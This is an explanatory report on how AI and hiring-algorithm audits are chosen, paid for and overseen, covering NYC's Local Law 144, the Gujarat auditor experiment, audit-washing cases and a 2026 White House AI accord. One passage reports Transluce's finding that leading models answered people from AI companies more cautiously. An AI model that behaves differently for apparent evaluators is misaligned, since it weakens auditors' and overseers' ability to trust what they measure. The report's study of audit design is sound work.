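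Few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that a search of 391 employers' websites found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers had open jobs in the city at the time, and the researchers found audits for 14 of them (5%) and notices for 12 (4%). The researchers spent at most 30 minutes on each employer and may have missed some documents, but few applicants would search for longer. By early November 2024, researchers knew of 116 public audits in total.

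Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so these numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke it. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if its score is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules the other evidence. An employer can therefore conclude that its tool is exempt because recruiters give equal weight to an interview, and it does not have to publish that conclusion or its reasons. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law.

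Employers with poor results have the strongest reason to decide that they are exempt, since a published ratio of 0.50 could help a rejected applicant sue. This can make the published audits misleading as a group. Suppose 100 employers test their tools and 30 fall below the four-fifths threshold. If all 70 with good results publish them, but only 3 of the others do:

share of published audits below the threshold = 3/73 ≈ 4%

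The true share is 30%. Consumer Reports found that most of the published audits met the threshold, but it also mentions forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools do not. Selective publication could explain both findings.

Better enforcement could have exposed employers who wrongly considered themselves exempt, but the city relied mainly on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know an employer is using. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. Those 17 are not proven violations, but a few borderline judgements cannot explain so large a difference. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals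 increased risk for employers* (2026) says that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's reviews. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations.

Illinois leaves developers less room to exempt themselves, because coverage depends on revenue and computing power rather than on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. The state can verify revenue fairly easily, but it may have to rely on the developer's own records to establish how much computing power went into a model.

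## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both the Digital Services Act and the Illinois law, the company commissions its own auditor. This can bias the findings even if nobody asks the auditor to change them.

Suppose experts disagree about a borderline system, and only 20% of qualified auditors would pass it. If someone else picked the auditor at random, the system would have a 20% chance of passing. But the company might talk to five auditors and hire whichever seems most favourable:

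chance that at least one of the five would pass it = 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ ≈ 67%

All five auditors have given their honest opinion, so the bias comes entirely from the company's choice.

The hope of further business adds to the problem. Raji and colleagues collected evidence on this from other industries. Where car owners can choose who tests their car's emissions, they are significantly less likely to return to a station that failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. Financial auditors tended to do worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. But another study found that such opportunities did not lower the quality of expert reports written for takeover targets.

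Auditors can also become lenient through familiarity. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were easier on suppliers they had audited before. Replacing auditors regularly might help, but a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and the evidence on rotation is mixed.

Familiarity with staff is a particular concern when auditors work inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that such auditors join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

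### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would make auditors more truthful. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. For two years, the researchers compared factories that continued to choose and pay their auditors with a randomly selected group under new rules:

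1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

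Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Raji and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them. But the trial changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it supports the changes together and cannot show how much the source of payment mattered.

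### Would it work for AI?

A back-check depends on two competent people getting similar results when they measure the same thing. This is realistic for chimney smoke, but Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. The system may also respond differently to different auditors. In August 2026, Transluce reported that leading models' behaviour changed with the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously. A back-check could therefore contradict an honest auditor's findings.

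Back-checks would be most useful for narrow tasks. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records, or send a chatbot the same questions from a different account. A judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate would be much harder to check.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone with the right expertise for each role in the development team. If only three organisations can examine a leading model and two of them do business with its developer, only one independent auditor is left to assign. Random assignment is more practical for hiring software, where the tests are simpler and more firms can do them.

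Another difference is that Gujarat's regulator could penalise or close factories, so an accurate report was a threat to a polluter. If no regulator acts on AI audits, making them more accurate may not change how companies behave.

These differences make the remedy harder to copy in AI, but the original problem is no less likely there. Auditors in Gujarat misreported a physical quantity that others could remeasure. An auditor asked whether an AI company's controls are "working" has far more room to be lenient without saying anything provably false.

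### Ways to fund an audit

The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | How money or dependence could affect the findings |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays an auditor | The auditor can negotiate access and has money to do the work | The company can choose a lenient auditor or offer more work later |
| The company admits an unpaid evaluator | The evaluator has no fee to lose | The company can refuse to invite the evaluator back |
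| Grants support a university or civil society group | The group can choose its own target | A donor can stop the funding or favour certain subjects |
| A newsroom pays for its own investigation | The company has no control over publication | Editors may prefer striking failures to routine checks |
| A public body assigns and pays the auditor | The company cannot reward a favourable result | The public body may be short of money or under political pressure |

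Unpaid evaluators still need companies to invite them, and METR acknowledged that this had influenced its report on OpenAI. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that will continue after an unflattering result, but does not say who should provide it.

Auditors paid by a company can still criticise it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the auditors called some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights" in their final report in 2020. Facebook replied that it would not make every change the auditors wanted, and it was not obliged to.

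### Audit-washing

A company engages in audit-washing when it uses an inadequate audit to claim that it meets a law or standard. The German Marshall Fund cites Google, which submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it several times. Such an assessment compares a company's conduct with goals the company set itself, so it can be favourable even if those goals are too weak.

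A company can misuse an audit even if the audit is done well. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its product. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue controlled the scope of the audit, announced the results through its public relations channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Most people could therefore see only HireVue's account of the findings. Anyone who read the report and thought that account misleading would have risked breaking the agreement by publicly explaining why.

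Critics also objected that HireVue's focus on fairness drew attention away from its product's validity, meaning whether it could identify people who would do the job well. Software that scored applicants at random would, on average, select every group at the same rate, so it could pass a test of demographic parity even though it treated applicants arbitrarily and was useless to employers.

Raji and colleagues also argue that Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics was less independent because the company helped frame the questions. Some discussion with the company is useful, since companies often know which questions are technically possible to answer. But readers need to know which of the auditor's proposed questions the company rejected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessments could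 protect AI companies more than the public.

### A public board to oversee auditors

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, either within a public agency or as a separate institution. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Its accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion, and many people believe that Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to this.

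An AI board would set standards, monitor auditors and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also require companies to change auditors periodically and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. To stop companies from choosing their own auditors, a regulator or accreditation body could assign them, or a central fund could pay them.

Accreditation means an official body checks an auditor's competence before allowing it to work. Raji and colleagues surveyed auditing in fields including finance, children's products and organic food, and found that third-party auditors needed accreditation wherever the audited company chose and paid them. This is a sensible minimum, but an accredited auditor still has a financial incentive to please the company that pays it, as Arthur Andersen did despite employing many qualified accountants.

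Some evidence suggests that oversight improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whom the accounting board could inspect did better work than those it could not. However, the auditors it could not inspect mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences between countries may explain part of the result.

**Incident reports.** Raji and colleagues also want a national system for reporting harm from algorithms. Regulators would use the reports to decide which systems to audit first, and could offer contracts or bounties for examining systems that attract repeated complaints. Research on nursing homes gives some support to this idea, because complaints predicted how homes performed at later inspections.

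Complaints can also direct auditors to the wrong places. For example, people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets. Raji and colleagues therefore want regulators to seek out reports from minority groups, and companies to disclose which algorithms they use. A board could reserve some audits for randomly chosen systems, so that a lack of complaints would not protect a company from scrutiny.

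A board would have to pay for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. A US bill in 2022 proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission for algorithmic accountability. Lawmakers could cover the cost by charging companies a compulsory fee, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings and the companies could not choose the auditor.

The companies a board oversees could capture it, because many of the people qualified to run it would have worked for those companies or might hope to. A board could also become too attached to its own methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition products but for years did not measure how results differed between demographic groups. It began to do so only after *Gender Shades* was published, and found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American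 people than white men. Outsiders therefore need to remain free to conduct audits that the board has not approved.

Writing standards and accrediting auditors could take years, and models change much faster than that. Researchers seeking platform data under the Digital Services Act have already faced long delays. A board could reduce the delay by starting with well-understood tests and temporarily approving experienced auditors, though it would then rely on some auditors before it had fully checked them.

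### The White House accord

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the accord is under 400 words long and that Microsoft did not sign it.

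Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
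4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external auditors and makes sure that the company responds.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and, according to AFP, states no way to hold a company liable for breaking it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form or had previously promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In the meantime, a voluntary promise could still have some effect, because a company that publicly breaks it gives lawmakers a reason to act.

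The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some, which the White House published on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. These commitments are also voluntary.

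Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound. The table shows how much the terms leave to the companies, based on the descriptions by Mascellino, Stan and Desai.

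| Subject | What the terms provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Each company hires an external auditor or evaluator | Who qualifies, and what makes an auditor independent |
| Scope | The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work | Which tests to run, and what access the auditor gets |
| Publication | The auditor's findings go to a board committee | Whether the public or a regulator ever sees them |
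| Timing | Each company hires its auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |

Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for setting the standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in a draft of the standards. But Desai warns that a firm's objectivity can be questioned if it helped design the controls it is reviewing, and the accord does not say whether an auditor may do both.
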